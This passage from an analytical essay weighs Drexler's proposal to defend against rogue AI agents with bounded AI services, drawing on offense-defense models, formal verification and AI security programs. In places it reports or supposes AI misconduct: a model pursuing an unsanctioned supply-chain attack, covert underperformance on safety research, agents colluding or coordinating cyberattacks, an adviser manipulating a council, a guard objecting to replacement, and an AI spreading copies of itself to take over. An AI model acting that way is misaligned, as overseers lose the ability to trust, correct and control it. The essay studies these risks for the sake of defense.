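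Drexler's answer is to shorten deployment. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that AI will speed up every stage from design to production and adaptation, and that people will often get past bottlenecks that look binding. They might replace a slow process from end to end instead of patching its parts, or bypass an organization that will not change. Deploying four times as fast instead of twice as fast would save the city six months, whereas going from tenfold to hundredfold faster design would save about one. With deployment four times as fast and design ten times as fast, the city would finish in 7.2 months, comfortably before the agent in the table.

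How far this can go depends on how quickly AI can change the physical world. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI asks people who make such forecasts to think harder about what the construction would involve. Drexler considers manufacturing with atomic precision physically realistic but admits that it is "outside current credibility". With a factory of that kind, a city might have its interceptors in days, but a rogue agent that got hold of one might have its drones just as quickly, so the city would want its own factory running first.

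The defenders can also begin before the services are ready. They could build ordinary factories now, agree on who may install what on which roofs, and put up the best interceptors human engineers can design, then replace them later. Software defenses are easier to deploy, because a patch can reach millions of computers overnight if their owners accept it.

Drexler suggests an easier way to prepare. He writes that governments may keep competing until a late stage, while analysts quietly work out defensive plans that leaders can adopt when they change their minds. Such plans could save leaders months of argument. In the city's case, though, a finished design would save only the 1.2 months of design work, and the interceptors would still take a year.

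## Can security and defense be done without agents?

Unlike translating a text, defending a city has to continue for as long as anyone might attack it. If only an agent with open-ended goals can do that work, the defenders would have to build the kind of system they are preparing to defend against, and Drexler's argument would fail.

The answer depends largely on what "agent" means. Defending a city requires systems that act in the world, such as an interceptor that tracks a drone and fires at it, and in one ordinary sense such systems are agents. Drexler's argument requires only that no part of the defense has to be a unified agent like the profit maximizer.

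### Seven defensive tasks

Suppose a computer network controls the city's interceptors. Defending the city then includes defending the network, and the work divides into at least seven tasks. The times in the table are approximate.

| Task | Natural end? | Time to act | Does an opponent adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in the software | Yes, when the search or the budget runs out | Days or weeks | Between searches |
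| Repairing the flaws | Yes, when the new version passes its checks | Hours or days | After the repair is released |
| Proving code correct | Yes, when a checker accepts the proof | Weeks or months | Only by attacking what the proof leaves out |
| Watching for intrusions | No | Seconds or minutes | Constantly |
| Analyzing threats | Yes, with each report | Days | By planting false evidence |
| Responding to an attack | Yes, when the attack is over | Seconds or hours | Constantly |
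| Planning strategy | Each plan ends, but planning does not | Months | Over months or years |

An AI service can find and repair flaws in software much as it translates a text. It receives a program, returns a list of flaws or a corrected program, and stops. Watching for intrusions is harder to fit into this model because it never ends, but the city could divide it into separate tasks. Every hour, a simple scheduling program could give a fresh copy of an AI service the last hour's records, and the copy would return a list of suspicious events and stop.

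A patient intruder could steal one file a week, which would look innocent in any single hour. To catch this, each copy of the service would need notes from earlier copies. But as the notes become longer and less structured, the series of copies becomes more like a single agent that has been working for months, and a faulty copy could mislead later ones. The city could restrict what the notes may contain and have a different service check them, but it would probably miss a few more intruders as a result.

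Unlike translation, defense must resist attackers who want to shut it down, so self-preservation, one of Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals, is part of the task. In his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler treats protecting a system as a separate service from whatever the system does. One service would run the interceptors and another would protect their software, while still letting authorized people upgrade or replace it. Neither service would need to value its own survival. The city would still have to determine who is authorized, which is a hard problem, but computer security has long dealt with it without agents.

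### Forty seconds and a year

Drexler would have machines make split-second decisions, which he calls tactical, and have people make strategic decisions by choosing among options that machines suggest. How well this works depends on the attack.

Suppose the rogue agent's drones leave a warehouse two kilometers from city hall. At 50 meters per second, they will arrive in 40 seconds. If a duty officer needs 30 seconds to read the alert and approve a response, the drones will be 500 meters away when the first interceptor launches. The city council therefore has to set the rules before an attack. It might allow the interceptors to fire only at unregistered aircraft, only inside the city limits, and only 500 times before a person renews the permission. During the attack, the machines assign interceptors to drones.

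The arrangement is weakest in cases the council did not foresee. The agent might send 500 cheap decoys first, or fly its drones just below a medical helicopter. Drexler thinks surprises that call for a new large-scale strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, particularly if leaders have already had superintelligent-quality advice. He adds that a leader in a hurry could scan a menu of good options and make a gut choice, or could have already approved a strategy that allows great flexibility in an emergency. But an opponent who knows the rules will look for the situations the rules handle worst, so surprises will be rare only if the defenders' red team has examined those situations first. And a strategy that allows the machines great flexibility in an emergency still leaves some of the strategic decisions to them.

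Now suppose the agent takes a year. It buys the firm that maintains the interceptors, pays for the campaigns of two council candidates who think the system costs too much, and sends a stray drone over the city every month until the operators are used to false alarms. The council has weeks to think about each event, so it doesn't need to hand over its decisions for the sake of speed. But it is hard to notice that the events are connected. An AI service that analyzes ownership records, campaign accounts and drone logs together might detect the connection long before any official did, and the council would then depend heavily on its advice.

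An adviser that can see so much could also manipulate the council. Drexler's remedy is for developers to score the adviser only on the damage it expects if the council adopts its plan. Suppose it expects damage of 10 if the council adopts the plan and 50 if not, and the council will adopt the plan with probability p. If developers scored the adviser by the damage that follows, its expected score would be 10p + 50(1 − p). Lower is better, so the adviser could improve its score by raising p, perhaps by exaggerating the danger. Under Drexler's rule, the score is 10 whatever p is, so the adviser can't improve it by persuading the council.

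This works only if developers interpret "given" carefully. If a council adopts cheap plans only in quiet years, when there is little damage anyway, an adviser scored on those years would look good for recommending cheap plans. Developers should instead estimate what would happen if the council adopted the plan in any year, quiet or not, although this is harder to measure.

### Advisers and agents

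Drexler assumes that people can keep choosing among a machine's suggestions without losing much. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that they will lose a good deal. Branwen expects "agent AIs", which act, to be more economically competitive and more intelligent than "tool AIs", which only inform people.

The economic argument starts with speed, since a process can go no faster than its slowest step allows. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading system's decisions, making the rest of the system infinitely fast would only double its speed. A competitor with no overseer has no such limit. The human may eventually harm quality too, as chess shows. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people picked among moves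 the computer suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007 victories increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, and that people now mostly prepare openings before the game.

The argument about intelligence is that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose only to answer, and it can also act when acting helps. With enough experience, it should therefore do at least as well as a tool. Acting also helps a system learn. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human Go moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained. Similarly, a security service that can probe the city's network will probably learn more about its flaws than one that only reads the logs.

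Drexler could accept most of the argument about intelligence. Branwen's "actions" include choosing which part of an image to examine and which example to learn from next, and a service with a deadline can do both. AlphaGo learned by acting, but the resulting program only played Go. A system that can do more is also not better for every buyer, because it can do more damage. Branwen allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, and both should matter more to a city with armed interceptors than to a trading firm.

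The chess example is more troubling, because choosing among a machine's suggestions is the role that Drexler reserves for people. But unlike chess players, who agree on what winning is, a city council has to decide how much privacy or money to give up for safety, and people can contribute to that decision even if they are poor at calculation. Where the council has already settled its aims and only wants the best plan for achieving them, Branwen is probably right that its choices will mostly add mistakes. The post *Tools want to become agents* raises a related worry that the best plan for defending the city might use the city's most capable resource, the planning AI itself. A purely advisory system might therefore honestly recommend that the city put it in charge.

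### A guard on the night shift

The city might compromise by using an agent with a fixed mandate. The agent guards the network from ten at night until six in the morning, may disconnect any office computer but not the hospital's, and can't extend its own hours. It is still a service by the definition on LessWrong, because its result, resources and time are all limited, but it is also an agent, because it chooses its own actions to pursue a goal.

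This is less paradoxical than it sounds. LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit in Montreal, says agency depends on three things that come in degrees: the actions available to a system, how far it directs them toward goals, and its intelligence. The mandate limits the guard's actions and sets a deadline on its goal, but lets the guard be as intelligent as the city likes.

Whether an AI guard has any reason to care about later shifts matters more than the eight-hour limit in its contract. If the city starts each shift with a fresh copy, and developers trained the guard only on results within a shift, then gaining power for later nights would be wasted effort. If the same guard keeps its memory under the same contract, and developers reward it for a whole year without intrusions, it has in effect a year-long goal and might reasonably object to being replaced partway through the year.

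The guard also has to keep to its mandate in practice. In October 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an examination of why a model called Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its target through a supplier). The city should therefore give the guard no password that works at the hospital, rather than rely on telling it to leave the hospital alone.

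### Would the defenders conspire?

Even if services can perform every defensive task, they might deceive the people who rely on them. AI systems could check one another, but an obvious objection is that superintelligent systems would collude against the humans. Drexler replies that such collusion is fragile. It is easiest among a few similar actors who deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and know that they all share this situation, and when a conspiracy can succeed without including everyone. Developers can reverse all of these conditions by using many different systems, giving each only the information for its own task, resetting them between tasks, and making sure that a single defector can expose the plot.

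For the city, five services might propose places for the interceptors while ten critics look for weaknesses in the proposals. Drexler points out that people would want this arrangement anyway, because competing proposals and severe criticism produce better answers. He also considers the worst case, in which each system is clever enough to infer that the others exist and might cooperate with it. He argues that such a system would also infer that some of the others are judges and competitors with different aims, and would conclude that deception is too risky.

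Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that collusion is easy to avoid. Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and the founder of LawZero, argues that agents with overlapping goals have a rational incentive to work together, and cites recent incidents in which AI agents coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents suggest that collusion is more than a theoretical problem, but they don't refute Drexler, because they involved agents acting in the world and he was writing about systems that answer questions in isolation. Drexler's claim, in a section title, that collusion "can readily be avoided" is plausible only if defenders keep their systems separate, which is less convenient than letting them communicate.

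Defenders can also fail together without conspiring. Suppose ten critics each have a 70 percent chance of spotting a hidden weakness. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the chance may be as high as 30 percent. If even one weakness in a hundred is of a kind that none of the critics can detect, at least that share will get through, however many similar critics defenders add.

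Drexler lists similarity between AI systems as one of the conditions that favor collusion, so by his reasoning, critics should come from different developers and have different training. Such variety was easier to imagine in 2019, when each task had its own system, than now, when one general model can do many tasks. Models from different companies may also share faults, since they learn from much of the same human writing.

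A critic can also do poor work without colluding with others. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. The city could check for this by planting known weaknesses and counting how many each critic reports, provided the critics cannot tell which ones are planted.

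### A guard that only predicts

LawZero is trying to build a guard with no goals that it could share with the systems it watches. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The city might ask whether a certain order of batteries will end up in weapons, and the Predictor might return 0.3.

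Ordinary language models are first trained to imitate human writing, and they may pick up the writers' goals along with their knowledge. LawZero would therefore rewrite most of the training text as records of who said what. "These batteries are for crop sprayers" becomes "the buyer said that these batteries are for crop sprayers", which is true even if the buyer is lying. Only information like direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code would be included as plain fact. The Predictor would treat the buyer's claim as an unknown and estimate its probability from the other evidence.

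The training would also ignore the effects of the Predictor's forecasts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who wants to make accurate forecasts. He can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the forecast come true. An AI system might learn a similar trick if its developers rewarded it for forecasts that came true after release. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of data, and its developers could not choose between two trained versions based on how accurate their forecasts had been in use. Bengio and colleagues call this property "consequence-invariance".

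An ordinary program that people can inspect would then turn the predictions into decisions. Before releasing an answer, it would use the Predictor to compare the chance of certain harms with and without the release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the recipe works and a 30 percent chance that giving the user that answer would cause harm, so the program withholds it. The same program could check the actions of other AI systems. If the night guard tried to disconnect the interceptors, the program could block the command.

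The case for safety includes a mathematical bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The inequality is not very controversial, so the case depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a serious plot would require many false judgments that fit together, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a plot.

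I. J. Good's machine would also have needed many false judgments, but a single hidden goal could have produced them all. Similarly, a single fault in a neural network might cause a thousand matching errors, so counting the errors a plot requires may make it look less likely than it is. Bengio and colleagues reply that such errors would still make the Predictor less accurate, which training penalizes, or would show up in its explanations. They concede that beliefs the Predictor cannot put into words remain a problem.

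The bound also leaves out much of what a defender worries about: honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, inputs designed to fool the system, agents that people build around the Predictor, and several Predictors working together. An intruder would specialize in deceptive inputs, and Drexler's panel of critics would consist of several systems working together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the design, says more research is needed on whether the guard could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

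So far Scientist AI is mainly an argument. The 2026 paper lists requirements for rewriting the training text but gives no finished method. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which will help train and test the main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

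### Proofs from a prover nobody trusts

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK research funding agency ARIA, takes an approach that requires less trust in any AI system. People write a precise specification, such as "the interceptors never fire without a valid authorization code". AI systems write the software and search for a mathematical proof that it meets the specification. A small, conventional program then checks every step of the proof. If the checker is sound, it will reject a false proof even if the AI systems that produced it are careless, malicious or colluding.

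A proof also has to cover every case in the specification, whereas an AI system could pass a thousand tests by writing code that works only in those thousand cases. Proofs are usually hard to find but much easier to check. For systems such as power grids, where finding a full proof may be hopeless, Nora Ammann suggests in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that AI could search for a "certificate", a compact mathematical object whose existence guarantees the property in question. The checker would only have to confirm that the certificate is valid.

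The program, which Ammann now directs, began in 2024 with a larger aim. ARIA hoped to show that powerful AI could do useful work in the physical world from behind a "gatekeeper", which would let it act only with mathematical guarantees of safety, and to build a consensus that such AI should be deployed only this way. ARIA also intended to pay for specialized AI systems to do the mathematics. But in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained that general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA had set aside £18 million for training models, and it moved that money to proof tools that any AI system can use. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the program concentrates on making society more resilient.

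This is a setback for anyone who hoped that guards of this kind would surround every powerful AI system, but it fits Drexler's plan to prepare the world for dangerous agents. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. One aim is to protect code on millions of Android devices.

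The best evidence that such proofs stop attackers comes from an older program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. Experts had to do much of the proof work by hand, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI can remove this obstacle, but its eight projects have not yet shown that it can.

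Even a correct proof protects the city only against what the specification covers. The interceptors in the example would still fire for an intruder with a stolen code. People therefore have to examine the specification closely, and AI may well have helped to write it, so Ammann leaves open how much the method depends on AI systems being reliable and aligned. There is also no obvious specification for noticing that the crop-sprayer factory is making weapons. The city still needs the watchers, analysts and critics for that, along with any faults they share.

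## The offense-defense balance and when greater resources are enough

The city in the factory example kept 2,500 interceptors ready against at most 250 drones. But the agent can choose its target, so if it could attack any of a thousand cities and nobody knew which, each city would need 2,500 interceptors, or 2.5 million in all. Whether the defenders can supply this many depends on their total resources, the number of places they must protect, and the resources needed to stop one attack.

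### Costs, first strikes and recognizable weapons

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to stop an attack, relative to what the attacker spends. If $5 million worth of interceptors will stop $10 million worth of drones, the ratio is 0.5 and defense has the advantage. If stopping the drones takes $20 million worth of interceptors, the ratio is 2 and offense has the advantage. The political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann use the inverse ratio in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

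This ratio does not determine who gains by striking first. Suppose the city's interceptors are cheap and excellent but take an hour to switch on. Defense has the cost advantage, but an attacker who arrives without warning will win. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) treats these as separate questions. The cost ratio mainly affects arms races, while the advantage of striking first affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

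Jervis also asked whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. An army cannot invade another country with a fort, but it can use tanks either to invade or to repel an invasion. Whether weapons are distinguishable is a separate question from cost, because recognizably defensive weapons may still be too expensive to rely on.

### The security dilemma

Britain long needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but as Jervis points out, such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this position half correct, because Britain could still seize German colonies and ships in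 any quarrel. By contrast, a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors.

How badly states frighten one another depends on the cost ratio and on whether their weapons are recognizable. Jervis combined the two into four cases:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | A security dilemma, but states can often all be fairly safe |
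| **Weapons are recognizable** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; offensive weapons give warning of it | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the case in the upper right. The years before 1914 are a strange exception. Trenches and machine guns had given defense an overwhelming advantage, but Europe's leaders believed that attack would bring a quick victory, so they behaved as if they were in the most dangerous case. If they had recognized the advantage of defense, he writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

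Strong defenses may do little to keep the peace if governments misjudge how strong they are, and AI could make such misjudgments more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often far off, so rivals will probably disagree about how it affects the balance of power.

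Drexler uses Jervis's cases in *Coercive Cooperation*, where he argues that AI could move the world from the most dangerous case toward the most stable one. AI-designed defenses would protect states without threatening others, and verification would show which forces were defensive. But if offense starts with a large advantage, a defensive program that stops halfway could leave both sides worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate advantage rather than a large one. With a moderate offensive advantage, they must buy many weapons to deter each other, and the wars that still happen are big.

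### When both sides spend more

The offense-defense balance can change when both sides spend more, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, although most definitions treat it as a fixed feature of a technology. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the enemy can walk around it, so spending twice as much to wall off the whole border makes it far more than twice as hard to overcome. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

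They find the same pattern in a simple model of software. A program contains N unknown flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search for them at random, finding one for each unit of effort. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone has found. If both sides put in the same effort x, up to a maximum of N, then on average:

usable flaws = x × (N − x) / N

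If the program has ten flaws and each side spends one unit of effort searching for them, the attacker ends up with 0.9 usable flaws. The attacker has 2.5 if each side spends five units, 0.9 again at nine units, and none at ten. Early on, the two sides seldom find the same flaws, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Later, the defender has found most of the flaws, so more searching leaves the attacker with fewer. Better AI tools for finding flaws act like an increase in both sides' effort, so by this reasoning they could help attackers for a time and defenders in the end.

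The later gain for defenders depends on certain conditions. Enough spending has to close every route of attack, and a closed route has to be safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets these conditions, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in each other's way before they formed a solid wall. They use a formula from the military literature. If every missile that gets past the defense hits its target, and each interceptor has a chance P of destroying the missile it is aimed at, then:

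expected hits = missiles × (1 − P)^(interceptors per missile)

Suppose P, the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, is 90 percent. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, while a thousand against a thousand produce a hundred, so equal increases on both sides help the attacker. But if the defender has four interceptors for each of the thousand missiles, the expected number of hits falls to 0.1. Garfinkel and Dafoe keep the ratio of missiles to interceptors fixed and increase the total, whereas Drexler proposes changing the ratio. If interceptors fail independently of one another, a rich enough defender can win even where raising both sides' spending equally favors the attacker.

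### The cost of protecting a thousand sites

This is why Drexler does not require defense to be cheaper than offense. A simple model shows how large the defenders' advantage must be.

An attacker can spend a budget A on any one of n sites. Holding a site against that attack costs k × A. The defenders don't know which site the attacker will choose, so they have to hold them all:

cost of full protection = n × k × A

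If defense costs half as much as attack at each site (k = 0.5) and there are 1,000 sites, the defenders need 500 times the attacker's budget. If defense costs twice as much as attack, they need 2,000 times the attacker's budget. Drexler is therefore right that defense need not be cheaper than attack, but the required advantage in resources may be enormous. At k = 0.5, protecting the 1,000 sites against an agent with $10 million costs $5 billion, which a large country could pay, but protecting them against an agent with $10 billion costs $5 trillion.

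The defenders therefore have a strong interest in keeping the agent poor, since every dollar it fails to obtain saves them $500. For a related reason, Drexler pairs massive deployment with verification in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, arguing that together they can neutralize existing offensive systems and prevent the deployment of new ones. The defenders can also reduce n. If one group of interceptors can reach any of 50 cities in time, a thousand cities require only 20 groups, and if inspectors find the drone factory, a single raid protects every city.

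Software may allow the largest reduction in defense costs. A team can write one patch and send it to a thousand sites for little more than it costs to protect one, so the total barely depends on the number of sites. Attack code is just as easy to copy, though, and an attacker who finds a shared flaw first may be able to enter every site. Someone also has to install the patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's encouraging result for defenders assumes that companies invest in defense. Leading technology companies do, but other organizations may not.

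### One success and many attempts

In the model, defenders spend resources on protecting all n sites, while the attacker spends resources on attacking only one. The model therefore already includes the disadvantage that critics of defensive strategies often raise, that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. Defenders face this disadvantage in full if losing a single site would be a catastrophe, as it might be with a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens.

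But Drexler concludes only that no agent will take over the world, which allows for some damage. Suppose the agent has to capture 100 of the 1,000 cities at the same time to win. It can then spend only A/100 on each, so the defenders can hold each city for a hundredth of the earlier cost, and their total falls from 500 times the agent's budget to five times. A world that can lose a few cities without losing control is therefore much cheaper to defend, although people in those cities would still be harmed.

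AI may also let an attacker try millions of different attacks on the same site. Andrew Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many layers of defense would offset them. If an attack has to pass d layers, each of which fails with probability p, and there are N independent attacks, then:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p^d)^N

Suppose each layer is so weak that it fails 43 percent of the time. With ten layers, the chance that any of five attacks gets through is about one in a thousand. With 25 layers, the chance is about the same for a million attacks. Defenders therefore need only two and a half times as many layers to withstand 200,000 times as many attacks.

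The result depends on the layers failing independently, but one stolen administrator's password might open all 25. Extra layers also cost money and inconvenience the people who work behind them. And an attacker that learns can break one layer, remember how, and move on to the next, so the defenders have to catch it while it is still trying. In Lohn's example, each of 15 layers takes an average of 20 attempts to break. If the defenders detect 5 percent of attempts and repair the damage each time, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is below 5 percent.

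### Hospitals, laws and unknown attacks

Defenders also have work to do besides defense. A hospital can't use an AI security system that mistakenly shuts down its operating rooms once a month, while an attacker whose program fails can run it again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders have difficulty adopting AI tools in critical sectors because there are no standard quality checks for them, and that attackers don't face this constraint. Defenders usually also have to obey the law and get approval. These constraints raise k in the model, and an agent that doesn't care about breaking things can exploit them.

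Defenders, however, control the networks being attacked. They can redesign them, watch them constantly and require a person's approval before a risky action. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists nine such advantages for defenders and nine for attackers, and concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favor offense or defense in cyber conflict. Even the present ratio is hard to measure. Lohn mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. Any precise value of k in the model is therefore a guess, so defenders would need a wide margin.

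A large advantage in resources is less useful against an attack that nobody has imagined. If the red team in Drexler's design contest thinks only of drones and the agent attacks the water supply, having a hundred times as many interceptors will not help. Drexler replies in *Coercive Cooperation* that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." He calls this a truism, and it is nearly true by definition, since any resources that failed could be called badly positioned. His example of an engineered pandemic is more useful. If the pandemic were unstoppable once it began, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism. Defenders may therefore be able to block an attack at an early step even if they could not stop it later. They still have to know what to look for, and Drexler admits that intervention on this scale immediately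 suggests a dystopia.

Defenders could also hold some resources back and build new defenses when surprised, if they can build quickly. But existing strategic forces change very slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest American ballistic missile submarines. Construction of the first formally began in 2020, the builders expect to finish it in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up science appreciably, an adversary might find ways to defeat such a system faster than its owner could modify it.

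### When a shield looks like a threat

Greater resources can create danger even when the defenses work. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against ballistic missiles, a counterintuitive choice that makes sense given the numbers.

Suppose that two rival countries, North and South, have 1,000 missiles each, and North builds 300 interceptors that work 90 percent of the time. If South fires all its missiles, the interceptors stop about 270 and the other 730 or so arrive. But if North strikes first and destroys 900 of South's missiles, South can retaliate with only 100. North can then aim three interceptors at each, and on average 0.1 missiles arrive. South will notice that the shield is nearly useless unless North attacks first.

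According to Jervis, fear of this situation was one reason for the agreements against missile defense. It also explains why some supporters of arms control opposed interceptors around cities but favored them around missile bases, where they would protect a country's ability to retaliate. Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" program of the 1980s, met the same objection. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) recounts that many analysts thought a missile shield would make an American first strike more likely and might provoke the Soviet Union to act rashly.

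Drexler's defenders could easily end up in North's position. A rogue agent's 100 missiles pose the same problem as the 100 missiles that South has left, so a shield big enough to stop the agent is also big enough to support a first strike. North may want the shield only for the agent, but South cannot see North's intentions, and North's next government may have different ones.

If South built 300 interceptors too, each country might hope to survive a war by starting it. But with 4,000 interceptors each, either country could expect to stop all 1,000 of the other's missiles even if it were attacked without warning, so neither would gain much by striking first. This supports Drexler's preference for defense on a massive scale, but the two countries would have to get from 300 interceptors to 4,000 without a war. They would need fewer interceptors if they scrapped missiles as they built. If each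 kept only 75 missiles, 300 interceptors each would give the same ratio of four interceptors per missile.

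## Software and networks as the test case

Software is a real test case, whereas the interceptors and the drone factory are imaginary. AI systems already attack and defend software, and people have begun to measure how well. Software also matters because many takeover scenarios start there. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* quotes one by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an AI breaks into most of the world's computers and runs millions or billions of cooperating copies of itself on them. If defenders could make computers impossible to break into, that AI would need another way to grow.

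Drexler thought this was already partly possible. He wrote in 2019 that practical operating systems could provide "mathematically provable, hence unhackable, security guarantees", and he cited one called seL4. This is probably the strongest claim in his proposal, because an unhackable computer would be safe from any attacker, however intelligent.

### What the seL4 proof rules out

seL4 is a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what each program may do with the computer's memory and devices. Suppose the computer that fires the city's interceptors also runs a program that displays camera pictures. On an ordinary system, an attacker who took over the camera program might use a flaw in the kernel to reach the firing program. The developers of seL4 have proved that their kernel does what its specification describes and nothing else, and a computer has checked the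 proof. They have also proved that no program can change or read data without permission. An attacker who controls the camera program is therefore stuck inside it, provided that the city set the permissions correctly.

A cleverer attacker cannot find a flaw that the proof rules out, just as a cleverer mathematician cannot find the largest prime number. But the attacker can look for a false assumption. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a list that includes these four:

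| The proof assumes that | In the city, this could fail if |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Someone tampers with the processor before delivery |
| About 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines of startup code are correct | The people who reviewed them missed a mistake |
| No other device misbehaves when it writes to memory directly | A faulty network card overwrites the kernel |
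| Secrets do not leak through timing | The camera program infers a secret from how long another program takes |

The developers rightly argue that such a list is a strength because reviewers can concentrate on a few small parts instead of reading many thousands of lines, although attackers can read the list too.

A proof also cannot correct a bad specification. According to the seL4 website, proofs show exactly what people stated, which is "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". If the city gives the camera program permission to send commands to the interceptors, the kernel will deliver them. A proof doesn't help against an intruder with a valid password either. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI models from four large companies got into real computer systems while undergoing security tests. Most of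 them used simple methods, such as login details that someone had left exposed.

"Unhackable" is therefore too strong a word, but the proof does rule out a large class of attacks on a computer with sound hardware and sensible permissions, which testing cannot do.

The other difficulty is the amount of labor required. The kernel that researchers first verified had only about 8,700 lines of C. According to System Knowledge's *seL4 and capability kernels*, an anonymous technical guide, the work took about 21 person-years and the finished proof was about 400,000 lines long. At that rate, proving a million lines of code correct would take some 2,400 person-years, and many everyday systems are larger than that. AI could greatly reduce this labor, but how far it has done so by late 2026 is uncertain, and ARIA is still testing this in projects on software in real use. A hundredfold reduction would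 leave about 24 person-years for the million lines.

Defenders can prove the kernel correct and use it to confine everything else, so that a flaw in the camera program harms only that program. They may then not have to prove a million lines of code. This is a good plan for a new interceptor, but it is less useful for hospitals and water companies, which already own thousands of computers that run on unproved kernels. Most defenders will have to find and repair flaws one at a time for years to come.

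### Thirty-eight thousand findings and 217 repairs

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI could find and repair software flaws. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and the systems earned points for finding the flaws and for supplying repairs that worked. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, and supplied repairs for 11. The average task cost about $152.

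The AI companies built similar systems. Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security repairs to open-source projects in six months. Human researchers reviewed every repair before submitting it, which is a sensible precaution but makes the number of repairs depend partly on the number of reviewers.

A much larger trial, Project Glasswing, began in early April 2026. Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. In response, about 50 partners received access to the model to search their own code. INL, a US national laboratory, describes the project as an emergency coalition of technology and security firms. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Glasswing is the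 closest thing so far to the head start in Drexler's proposal.

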